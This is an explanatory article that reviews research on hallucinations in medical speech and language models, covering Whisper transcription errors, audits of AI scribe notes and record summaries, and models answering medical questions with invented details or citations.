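# Hallucination in medical and clinical uses of language and speech models

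## Why did a transcription tool used by doctors write things nobody said?

Doctors and hospitals now use speech and language models to transcribe consultations, draft clinical notes, summarise records and answer medical questions. The models sometimes hallucinate in each of these tasks. When a model works from a source, such as a recording, transcript or patient record, a hallucination is output text that has no basis in that source. If the model answers a question from memory instead, a hallucination is a fluent but false statement. Some researchers prefer the word confabulation. An omission is the opposite error, in which the output leaves out a clinically relevant fact that is in the source.

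Much of the concern centres on AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note for the clinician to approve. The company Nabla sells one. Its *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) explains that a speech recogniser, a model that turns recorded speech into text, produces a transcript, and a large language model then writes the note from that transcript.

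Both the speech recogniser and the language model that writes the note can invent text. A reader can catch the language model's additions by checking the note against the transcript. The recogniser's additions are harder to catch because they appear in the transcript alongside the patient's real words, and the language model has no recording to check them against.

### What the Associated Press reported

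On 26 October 2024 the Associated Press published an investigation of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released openly in 2022 and that is built into many other products. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) drew on interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and academics. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. A machine learning engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcriptions, and another developer found them in nearly all of the 26,000 transcripts he had made. Whisper's transcript of one recording included a drug that does not exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

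Nabla's medical transcription tool used a version of Whisper, despite OpenAI's warning against high-risk uses. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

None of the error counts came from those visits. Burke and Schellmann had no figure for how often an invented sentence reached a real patient's note, explaining that consultations are confidential and Nabla erased the audio. The developers' counts are also rough. Each came from one person's work, without a published method, and the unit was a whole transcript or a stretch of hours. A hallucination rate is the share of units that contain a hallucination, so it depends heavily on the size of the unit, since a recogniser has hundreds of chances to make an error in a long transcript.

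Even the invented antibiotic came from a research interview, not a clinic. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speaker recalled only falling ill with some kind of virus, and that Whisper added the drug and the remark that it sometimes made things worse.

### The experiment behind the report

That interview is part of the material that Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used in *Careless Whisper*, the first large outside test of Whisper's hallucinations. Hilke Schellmann is an author of both the study and the AP article, and the Pulitzer Center helped fund both. The article disclosed the shared funding but not the shared author. The study and the article's account of it therefore count as one piece of evidence, and the developers' stories are a separate, weaker one.

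The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. Participants talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. Koenecke and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of this speech into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long and averaging ten seconds, and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023.

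Running Whisper twice on the same audio helped reveal invented text, because Whisper tends to transcribe real speech the same way each time, while the text it invents changes. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first run added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added egg wash. A program flagged segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the human transcript, and the researchers then checked those segments by hand.

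They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some segments produced a hallucination in only one of the two runs, so 312 of about 26,000 transcriptions contained one, or about 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the filter would have missed any invented text that was identical in both runs. At 1.2% per ten-second segment, an hour of speech would contain about four hallucinations, which fits the developers' stories fairly well.

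The researchers judged 38% of the 312 hallucinated transcriptions to be harmful. They counted violent or sexual content and stereotypes (19%), invented names, relationships or health conditions (13%), and false authority, such as web links or thanks to viewers (8%), with some overlap. The second group would do the most damage in a medical record. The researchers were judging what harm the text could do if someone relied on it, and nobody had relied on these transcripts.

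Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, against 1.2% for controls. The gap persisted when the researchers matched the groups on age, gender, education and other traits. Pauses seem to explain a good part of it. On average, 41% of an aphasic speaker's segment contained no voice, against 15% for controls. In a statistical model, the share of silence predicted hallucination, while aphasia had only a weak additional effect. The problem would then extend to other people who speak haltingly. Koenecke and colleagues mention the very old and people speaking a second language, both of whom are common in clinics.

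By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations. Retesting only old failures can overstate the improvement, because a new version may fail on other segments. The researchers therefore also reran 250 segments drawn at random from the full set, and one contained a new hallucination. The update seems to have reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them.

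### How silence becomes text

Whisper has an encoder, which turns up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The decoder gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the audio and on the text it has already written. For audio x and a transcript of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the probability of the whole transcript is a product:

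P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

When speech is clear, the audio determines nearly every word Whisper writes. Silence and background noise rule out very little, so Whisper falls back on which words usually followed which in its training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder as a language model whose prior, its learned expectation about text, takes over when the acoustic evidence is weak. Whisper also has to predict when to write nothing, and it does this badly. As a safety check, it estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, but this estimate comes from the same decoder that produces the invented text.

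In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave the large-v3 version of Whisper 301,317 files containing no speech, such as recordings of traffic, animals, machinery or silence. The correct transcript was always empty, but Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of the files. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you", another tenth were "thanks for watching", and some included credits for volunteer subtitlers. The researchers attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts, where captions like these often accompany a quiet stretch at the end.

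A second experiment more closely resembled a conversation with gaps. The team took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noise before the speech, after it, or both. One second of noise had almost no effect. With 30 seconds, Whisper produced a known stock phrase or a loop of repeated words for 44.5% of the files.

The invented antibiotic is more worrying than a subtitle credit, which nobody would mistake for a patient's words. The same formula explains it, because each token depends on the text so far and invented text therefore tends to fit its context. After a sentence about a viral illness, a sentence about medicine is a likely continuation. A list of stock phrases will not catch inventions like this. Even on pure noise, about a third of the hallucinations that Barański and colleagues collected appeared only once.

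### Remedies and their price

Engineers can cut out the non-speech before Whisper receives it, delete known phrases afterwards, or change the decoder. The price usually shows up in word error rate, the standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy:

word error rate = (substituted + inserted + deleted words) / words actually spoken

Insertions count, so the rate can exceed 100%.

The first approach uses a voice activity detector, a small separate model that marks where someone is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off the decoder's 20 attention heads (components that select which earlier information to use) one at a time. They found three that together accounted for most of the hallucinations on city noise, and retrained only those three, using noise paired with blank transcripts. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space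 Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) compared the decoder's internal activity on noise that triggered text with its activity on noise that did not. Without changing the model's weights, they subtracted the difference during transcription whenever Whisper's own estimate suggested there might be no speech. All results below are for Whisper large-v3, and hallucination rates are shares of audio files.

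| Remedy | Test audio for hallucination | Hallucination rate | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting non-speech (Barański and colleagues) | Speech with added noise | 21.3% → 0.2% | 104.8% → 8.0% |
| Retraining three heads (Wang and colleagues) | City noise | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Adjusting decoder activity (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | City noise | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

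The two "before" figures for city noise come from the same model and the same collection of sounds, but Wang and colleagues counted any output, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted only output that remained after Whisper's no-speech check. The error rates in the column are not comparable either, because the first is for the noisy test files and the other two are for clean audiobook readings.

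Cutting silence before transcription looks like the best trade-off. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's own comparison, a version of Whisper with a voice detector in front had an average hallucination rate of about 5% on three noise collections, compared with 47% for plain Whisper, and it also had a lower word error rate on audiobooks. But detectors make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a widely used one that correctly classified only 61% of clips in a collection of everyday noises. Detectors also remove only non-speech, so they don't prevent hallucinations while someone is speaking.

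Retraining can also damage a model's ability to transcribe real speech. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder on noise, hallucinations almost disappeared, but the word error rate rose to 100%, which made the model useless. Zolkepli found a milder case in a Malaysian version of Whisper whose makers had added non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words on 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for the original, but recovered only 41.1% of a set of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. Zolkepli instead trained models on both noise with blank transcripts and clips of a synthetic voice speaking the stock phrases. The best of these models wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but lost a little accuracy in English and more across 58 languages. It also still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without speech.

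A speech recogniser trained to output nothing when it detects no speech may hallucinate less but omit more of what was said in a consultation. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method rejected 2.86% of the clean audiobook clips as containing no speech. Omitting a sentence about an allergy could matter as much as inventing one about a drug. None of these experiments used recordings of consultations.

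### Was it only Whisper?

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues tested six rival systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on the 187 segments on which Whisper had already failed. They found no hallucinations, and believed the problem was "an OpenAI-specific concern". The test shows whether the rivals shared Whisper's failures, but it is weak evidence about whether they fail on other audio.

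Finding no hallucinations from a single rival is weak evidence that it hallucinated less than Whisper. If it hallucinated exactly as often as Whisper, in 1.2% of transcriptions, but on unrelated segments, it would produce about two hallucinations in any 187 segments, and none about one time in nine. Finding none from all six rivals is much harder to attribute to luck, so as a group they probably did hallucinate less than Whisper at the time. Mei and colleagues gave six services a larger set of AphasiaBank recordings and also confirmed hallucinations only in Whisper's output. They confirmed 56, including 53 in the speech of people with aphasia, but their transcripts date from October 2023.

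In more recent tests, recognisers other than Whisper also hallucinated. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on recordings of earnings calls. Four were versions or derivatives of Whisper and three came from Nvidia. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked any text that matched no sound in the audio. All seven recognisers hallucinated, with rates ranging from 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. Nvidia's three models hallucinated on between 30% and 34% of clips, compared with 23.8% for Whisper large-v3.

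The team deliberately chose clips on which the seven transcripts disagreed most, so these percentages do not estimate everyday performance. Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services were not in the test, so the 2024 results of zero for those companies still stand, with all their limits. HALAS does show that models from companies other than OpenAI also hallucinate, and that hallucinations occur in clips containing speech, since the annotators had excluded clips without any. This is relevant to medicine because Heidi Health, another scribe vendor, reports building its speech recogniser on Parakeet V2, one of the three Nvidia models, after further training on 1,500 hours of clinical audio. HALAS did not test whether that training removed the hallucinations.

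HALAS also shows why buyers could miss the problem. Hallucinations occurred in clips with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one error per sixteen words, and the error rates of clips with and without hallucinations overlapped heavily. The formula gives every word the same weight, so inserting "not" into a sixteen-word sentence raises its error rate by the same 6.25 percentage points as inserting "okay". Averaging hides even long inventions. If Whisper had added ten words to each hallucinated transcription in the AphasiaBank study, its overall word error rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

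### Nabla's reply

Nabla chose Whisper based on 2023 tests that compared speech recognisers by word error rate and by the share of spoken medical terms that each one missed. If a recogniser adds a drug that no one mentioned, the second score does not change, because it counts only terms that someone said.

Two days after the AP article, Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own model on top of Whisper, with 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio, rather than using Whisper as OpenAI had released it. Its software also split each draft note into single facts and used a language model to check each one against the transcript and the patient's other information. This check can catch what the note-writing model adds, but it is much less useful against text the speech recogniser invents, because that text is already in the transcript. Nabla also said that users had never reported hallucination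 as a significant issue in 9 million consultations, but busy clinicians may not notice a plausible sentence that nobody spoke.

On 30 October, Nabla (2024) reported a more direct test. It had run the study's 187 segments through its own model, and its reviewers had found no hallucinations. This is some evidence in the model's favor, but like the earlier comparison with rivals, the test covered only segments where the original Whisper was known to fail. By December 2023, Whisper itself failed on only 12 of them. A fairer test would have used all 13,140 segments or, better still, a sample of consultations.

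It is unclear how much of Whisper remains in the product. Nabla (2026) announced in July 2026 that it had rebuilt its "full speech stack" for a Mac dictation app, but did not name the underlying model. MedOne Systems' *IRM Requirements* (2026), which summarises Nabla's technical description from November 2025, gives an average transcription accuracy of 95% and lists transcription accuracy as a key risk. This average does not separate words the system misheard from words it made up.

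## How often do AI-written clinical notes contain invented facts?

In the largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI-written notes so far, doctors found hallucinations, meaning content the consultation transcript did not support, in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to compare 450 notes with the transcripts of mock consultations. A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote all but one batch of the notes. Two doctors read each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors rated 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

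The doctors also checked the transcripts for clinically relevant facts missing from the notes, and found them in 1,712 of 49,590 sentences (3.45%). Only 16.7% of these omissions were major, but omissions were so much more common than hallucinations that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations, 286 to 84.

Every author worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. The notes came from 18 rounds of attempts to improve the company's prompts, with 25 notes in each round, and the results varied a lot. One of the best rounds had a single major hallucination. In a different round, GPT-4 broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. That round had 54 hallucinations, compared with nine in an earlier round that skipped this step. The 1.47% is an average over all these attempts, so it doesn't describe any one product.

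A clinician reads whole notes, so the chance that a note contains at least one hallucination matters more than the rate per sentence. If each sentence carries the same 1.47% risk, independently of the others, then for a 20-sentence note:

P(at least one hallucination) = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which would mean 35% of notes contained a hallucination. Both figures are probably too high, because hallucinations cluster. A 20-sentence note contains 0.29 hallucinated sentences on average, so if they always came in pairs, only about 15% of such notes would contain any. In the Tortus data, hallucinations clustered at least between rounds, since the round with the list of facts produced 28% of all the hallucinations in under 6% of the notes.

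### Three commercial scribes on the same consultations

In *One note in three*, published in August, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians spoke with actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American visits from a research collection, and the team wrote the remaining 40. Scribes B and C received replayed audio, while Scribe A received the transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats. The audit covered 565 notes in total.

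AI models did the searching and most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. For each of these, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and were told to reject the candidate if doing so was at all defensible. A third model decided when they disagreed, and 618 candidates remained.

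The 618 findings fell in 177 notes, so 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure of any kind. Additions made up 29.3% of the findings and omissions 23.1%. The largest group, at 33.5%, was wrong output, such as an altered dose or a symptom recorded as denied when the patient had reported it. Some of these errors are also hallucinations because they had no basis in the consultation. For example, one note recorded an ECG as performed when the clinician still had to arrange it. Hallucinations therefore probably account for more than 29.3% of the findings, but the share of notes with a verified hallucination can't exceed 31.3%.

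The most striking failures came from telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet Scribe C's note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Scribes B and C recorded examinations in ten consultations where the transcript showed that none had taken place. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When another patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C recorded the name as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug.

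The scribes filled gaps with specific invented details, as Whisper does on silent audio. Fox and colleagues did not count how often a scribe correctly marked something as unknown, so it is unclear how strong this tendency is. The test also left more gaps than many clinics would. The scribes had no patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex, and they had to work out dates from the day of the test. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

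Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This suggests that few of the 618 are false alarms. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged every one to be a real error too. The samples are too small to tell whether the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

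The team works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI and so stands to gain if buyers decide that scribes need more evaluation. The audit used none of Composo's commercial products. The team released the prompts, the findings and the supporting passages from the transcripts, but not the scribes' notes or the names of the products, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the per-product figures.

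### How the reviewer's instructions change the rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their method affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, under a more lenient instruction. It was told to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one. The notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

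The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the strict instruction, 27.8% of these notes were judged to have at least one error, compared with 96.5% under the lenient one. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 on its own flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.

This range has no single correct figure, and a vendor could quote either the strict or the lenient one for the same product. The strict figure is closer to the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, and the lenient figure is closer to the share that a careful clinician would want to edit.

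The method also affects which errors look most common. In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% in the study by Fox and colleagues. That study's strict reviewers upheld 24.6% of candidate errors from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% from the search for omissions. Checking whether a fact in the note appears in the transcript is easier than proving that a missing fact belonged in the note. The study's low share of omissions is therefore weak evidence that scribes rarely leave things out.

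The results are closer together when counted per note. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. They compare this with 18% in Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in which physicians in working clinics assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Omission was the most common problem those physicians reported, so they must have noticed hallucinations in fewer than 18% of the notes. However, the physicians assessed under 5% of the pilot's notes and relied on their own reading of them.

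*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the Tortus rate, which is per sentence. Rates per note can also count different things. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) evaluated the scribe sold by Suki, the lead author's company, on 97 recordings of real outpatient visits. Two clinicians read each note without knowing who had written it and answered yes or no to whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content. The answer was yes for 31% of notes, almost identical to the figure from Fox and colleagues, but Palm and colleagues counted only hallucinations.

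Fox and colleagues also describe a vendor's preprint (Bergman et al., 2026) in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

| Study | Unit | Reviewer | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | Two doctors, with a senior clinician settling disagreements | Hallucinations | 1.47% |
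| Fox and colleagues, strict | Note | Two AI models, with a third settling disagreements | Any failure | 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient | Note (sample of 115) | One AI model | Any failure | 96.5% |
| Palm and colleagues | Note | Two clinicians, one yes-or-no question | Hallucinations | 31% |
| Bergman and colleagues, automated | Note | Automated reviewer | Errors | 24.4% |
| Bergman and colleagues, human | Note | Clinicians working unaided | Errors | 6.2% |

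### Do clinicians invent less?

Clinicians' notes contain errors too, so a fair comparison requires the same reviewers to assess both kinds of note. When Palm and colleagues did this, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of notes written by an AI scribe and 20% of those written by physicians. The gap of 11 percentage points is more informative than either rate, because any quirk in how the reviewers understood the question would affect both rates.

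The physicians in this comparison had not met the patients and wrote from the same recordings and transcripts as the scribe, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for doctors documenting their own visits. One physician wrote all the notes in each specialty, so an unusually careful or careless writer could have shifted the result. The reviewers rated the scribe's notes as less accurate but more thorough, and preferred them overall by 47% to 39%.

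Asgari and colleagues found the opposite for hallucinations. Their one round of clinician-written notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's notes, and fewer omissions. They also argue that their best prompts produce better notes than human note-takers do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But different people reviewed the notes in that study, and the experiment by Fox and colleagues makes it hard to put much weight on such a comparison.

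The largest comparison across products was a Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty blinded raters scored the notes for accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. epocrates, a medical reference service, gives average scores of 38.4 for humans and 32.8 for AI in a heart failure case. The Hospitalist reports scores of 43.8 for humans and 20.3 for AI, out of 50, for a patient with back pain.

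Some recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. At least one visit had none of these problems, and the humans scored higher there too. However, the scores measure a note's overall quality, and a note can lose points for being disorganised or incomplete without containing anything false. The study is good evidence that the AI scribes wrote worse notes, but it gives no hallucination rate.

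A much smaller trial had the opposite result on quality. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient service and gave the AI notes an average of 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. But the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate, scoring 4.83 out of 5 against 4.67. The three studies with accuracy scores disagree about which notes are better overall. In all three, the clinicians' notes were more accurate, though two of the differences are small. So an AI scribe's note may well be more complete than a clinician's and still be somewhat more likely to contain a false statement.

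### How background noise becomes a false statement

The Tortus study compared notes with transcripts, so it could not detect anything a speech recogniser had invented earlier. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested transcription and note generation together. The researchers added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and a language model, Qwen3, turned each transcript into a structured record. The researchers kept Qwen3's settings the same throughout, so they could trace changes in the record to the noise.

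One patient described a dull ache in the right ankle. In the noisy version, the transcript also included a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug, though nobody had said either. A language model that faithfully summarises this transcript will add the drug to the patient's medications.

Other errors changed only a word or two. A patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless was recorded as managing three or four steps. Two hours of intense pain became two days of pain, which makes an emergency look less urgent. Whisper dropped the word "don't", so a patient who did not see a circular rash appeared to have one.

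Steady noise, such as traffic or office background sound, raised the word error rate by just 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe outputs, from 13.6% with clean audio. An output counted as unsafe if another model, GPT-5.2, scored it one or two out of five against a list of physician-checked facts. This measure includes omissions and reversed meanings as well as inventions, so it is not a hallucination rate. It also depends on GPT-5.2's judgement, and as the Fox experiment showed, a different reviewer could have produced quite different percentages. The increase is more informative than either percentage alone, because the same reviewer scored both versions.

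As a remedy for heavy noise, the team required Qwen3 to support each safety-relevant entry with an exact quotation from the transcript, and a program deleted entries whose quotations did not match. Unsafe outputs fell, but more fields were left blank. Like Nabla's check against the transcript, this method can't catch the invented diabetes drug.

### Summaries of existing records

Language models also invent facts when they summarise notes already in a patient's record, where there is no recording to transcribe. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the doctor's original note and found hallucinations in 42% of summaries and omissions in 47%. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo,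 hallucinated in 64%.

The models date from June 2023, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Part of the 42% also came from how the researchers prepared the data. They had removed identifying details from the notes, and in 15 of its 48 hallucinations GPT-4 made up details to replace them. Another 11 hallucinations were outpatient follow-up arrangements that nobody had made, such as a visit to a rheumatologist.

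An emergency physician scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and the average was only 0.57. But one hallucination scored 6. GPT-4 had filled a redacted passage with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine.

In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated a summarising tool that Epic, a maker of electronic health records, builds into its software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries across a system of seven hospitals, drawing on an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. The researchers built an automated detector that split the summaries into single facts and flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations.

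The headline's "twelve percent of time" is misleading because the detector flagged twelve percent of individual facts. The summaries contained about 60 facts each, so it flagged around seven per summary. Unless the flagged facts were concentrated in a minority of summaries, most summaries had at least one. This can't safely be compared with GPT-4's 42%, although it looks much worse. GPT-4 summarised a single note of about 800 words, while Epic's tool summarised a whole record, and residents may have let through details that an automated detector would flag.

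The reliability of the 11.79% figure depends on the detector's accuracy. In a validation set, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts and disagreed on about nine. If all nine were false alarms and the detector made them at the same rate elsewhere, the true figure would be closer to 9%. But the validation set covered only five summaries, too few to show how the detector performs across hundreds of different patients.

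A study at NYU Langone Health compared another Epic tool with physicians on 100 hospital admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior physicians then reviewed the summaries and found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Vendors and hospitals sometimes track how much of a draft clinicians change, but clinicians may edit a draft lightly because they missed its errors.

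## How often do language models invent facts when asked medical questions?

Published hallucination rates for individual models answering medical questions range from 0% to 100%, largely because researchers have asked different kinds of questions. Unlike a clinical note, an answer to a medical question often has no source text to check it against, so a judge must know the right answer or look it up to find a false statement.

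A model may state a false medical fact, for example that aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels, when it blocks an enzyme. It may cite a research paper that does not exist. It may also accept a false detail in the question and build on it, for example by interpreting a "serum neurostatin" test that researchers made up.

### False details in the question

The neurostatin test comes from an experiment by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They created 300 physician-checked patient cases, each with one invented lab test, sign or disease. Another invented detail was a "cardiac spiral sign", as HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports. Six models produced 5,400 answers in total, and an answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

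On average, the models did this in 66% of answers. GPT-4o, the best of the six, did it in 53%. When the researchers added a one-line warning that the information in the case might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. One of the senior researchers says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third.

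The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero, but this made no significant difference. This suggests that the hallucinations were not caused by randomness in word choice. Once a case mentions a cardiac spiral sign, an explanation of the sign is a likely continuation, as the invented antibiotic was for Whisper.

A newer model did worse without the warning and much better with it. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found that it elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs without a warning and 7.67% with one. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". Both findings could be right, because a model could volunteer fewer false facts and still accept false ones from a user.

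The size of the drop suggests that GPT-5 could usually detect that the detail was suspect but rarely flagged it unless prompted. The warning may instead have made the model more likely to question everything, including real findings. The hallucination rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it only covers invented details. Adding some real but obscure signs to the cases would help tell them apart.

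Few people will ask about serum neurostatin, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But patients misremember drug names, and AI scribes can put false details into records. A model that answers a question using a record with an invented aspirin allergy faces much the same test as the models in this experiment.

### Invented references

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions in May and June 2026. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and none had access to a search tool. Forty-five questions contained something made up, such as a non-existent brand of bracket listed among real ones. A program checked every citation against PubMed and CrossRef, two large databases of research papers.

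Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, most often a citation that the program could not verify. Some citation lookups failed for technical reasons, and excluding them lowers the figure to 74.2%. Even this may be too high, because the two databases do not reliably cover books, preprints and clinical guidelines. An answer was also counted as containing a hallucination if just one citation in a list of ten was bad.

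Allaf and Ozcan classed a hallucination as clinically consequential if it could change a patient's treatment. A detailed description of a nonexistent treatment protocol would count. Only 65 answers (13.0%) contained such a hallucination. The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of consequential hallucinations ranged only from 10% to 16%. Ranking the models by overall rate therefore mostly reflects differences in how they cite sources.

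The 13.0% is not an estimate for ordinary questions either. The coding rules could record an invented protocol only in answers to the 45 questions with a made-up element. Those questions produced 225 answers, so if all 65 consequential hallucinations were among them, the rate for those answers was 29%. For the other 55 questions, the rules would have missed most false statements about real treatments. The rules also did not count an invented protocol if the answer contained any hedging phrase.

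It is hard to tell whether invented references are becoming rarer. Allaf and Ozcan cite an earlier analysis of medical text from ChatGPT in which 47% of references were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate. Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, report that 13% of ChatGPT's references and 7% of DeepSeek's were fake or inaccurate. That was a small study of a single eye condition, and its lower figures could easily come from the topic or how the researchers counted.

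A model that can search should invent fewer papers, because it can copy a reference from a page it has opened. But a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it, and checking this requires reading the paper, not just looking up its title in a database.

### High scores and invented details

Current models do very well on older medical exams. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. They describe the older knowledge tests as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models score too highly for the tests to separate them. On a harder test, MedXpertQA, all the models together, many of them small, averaged about 24%.

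A multiple-choice exam records only which option a model picked, so a model can get full marks while giving an invented reason. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the benchmarks with checkable answers, most of them multiple choice, but eighth of twelve on the open-ended benchmarks, where other AI models judged written answers. These rankings reflect overall answer quality, not hallucination rates, but they show that exam performance is an imperfect guide to what a model writes.

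Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, assessed diagnosis and hallucination in the same answers. They took 67 difficult cases with stomach or bowel symptoms from Chinese casebooks, excluding any they could find online, and gave each case to seven models four times. Of the 1,876 responses, 685 (36.5%) contained a hallucination. The rate ranged from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so these rates mainly show how widely models differed in 2024.

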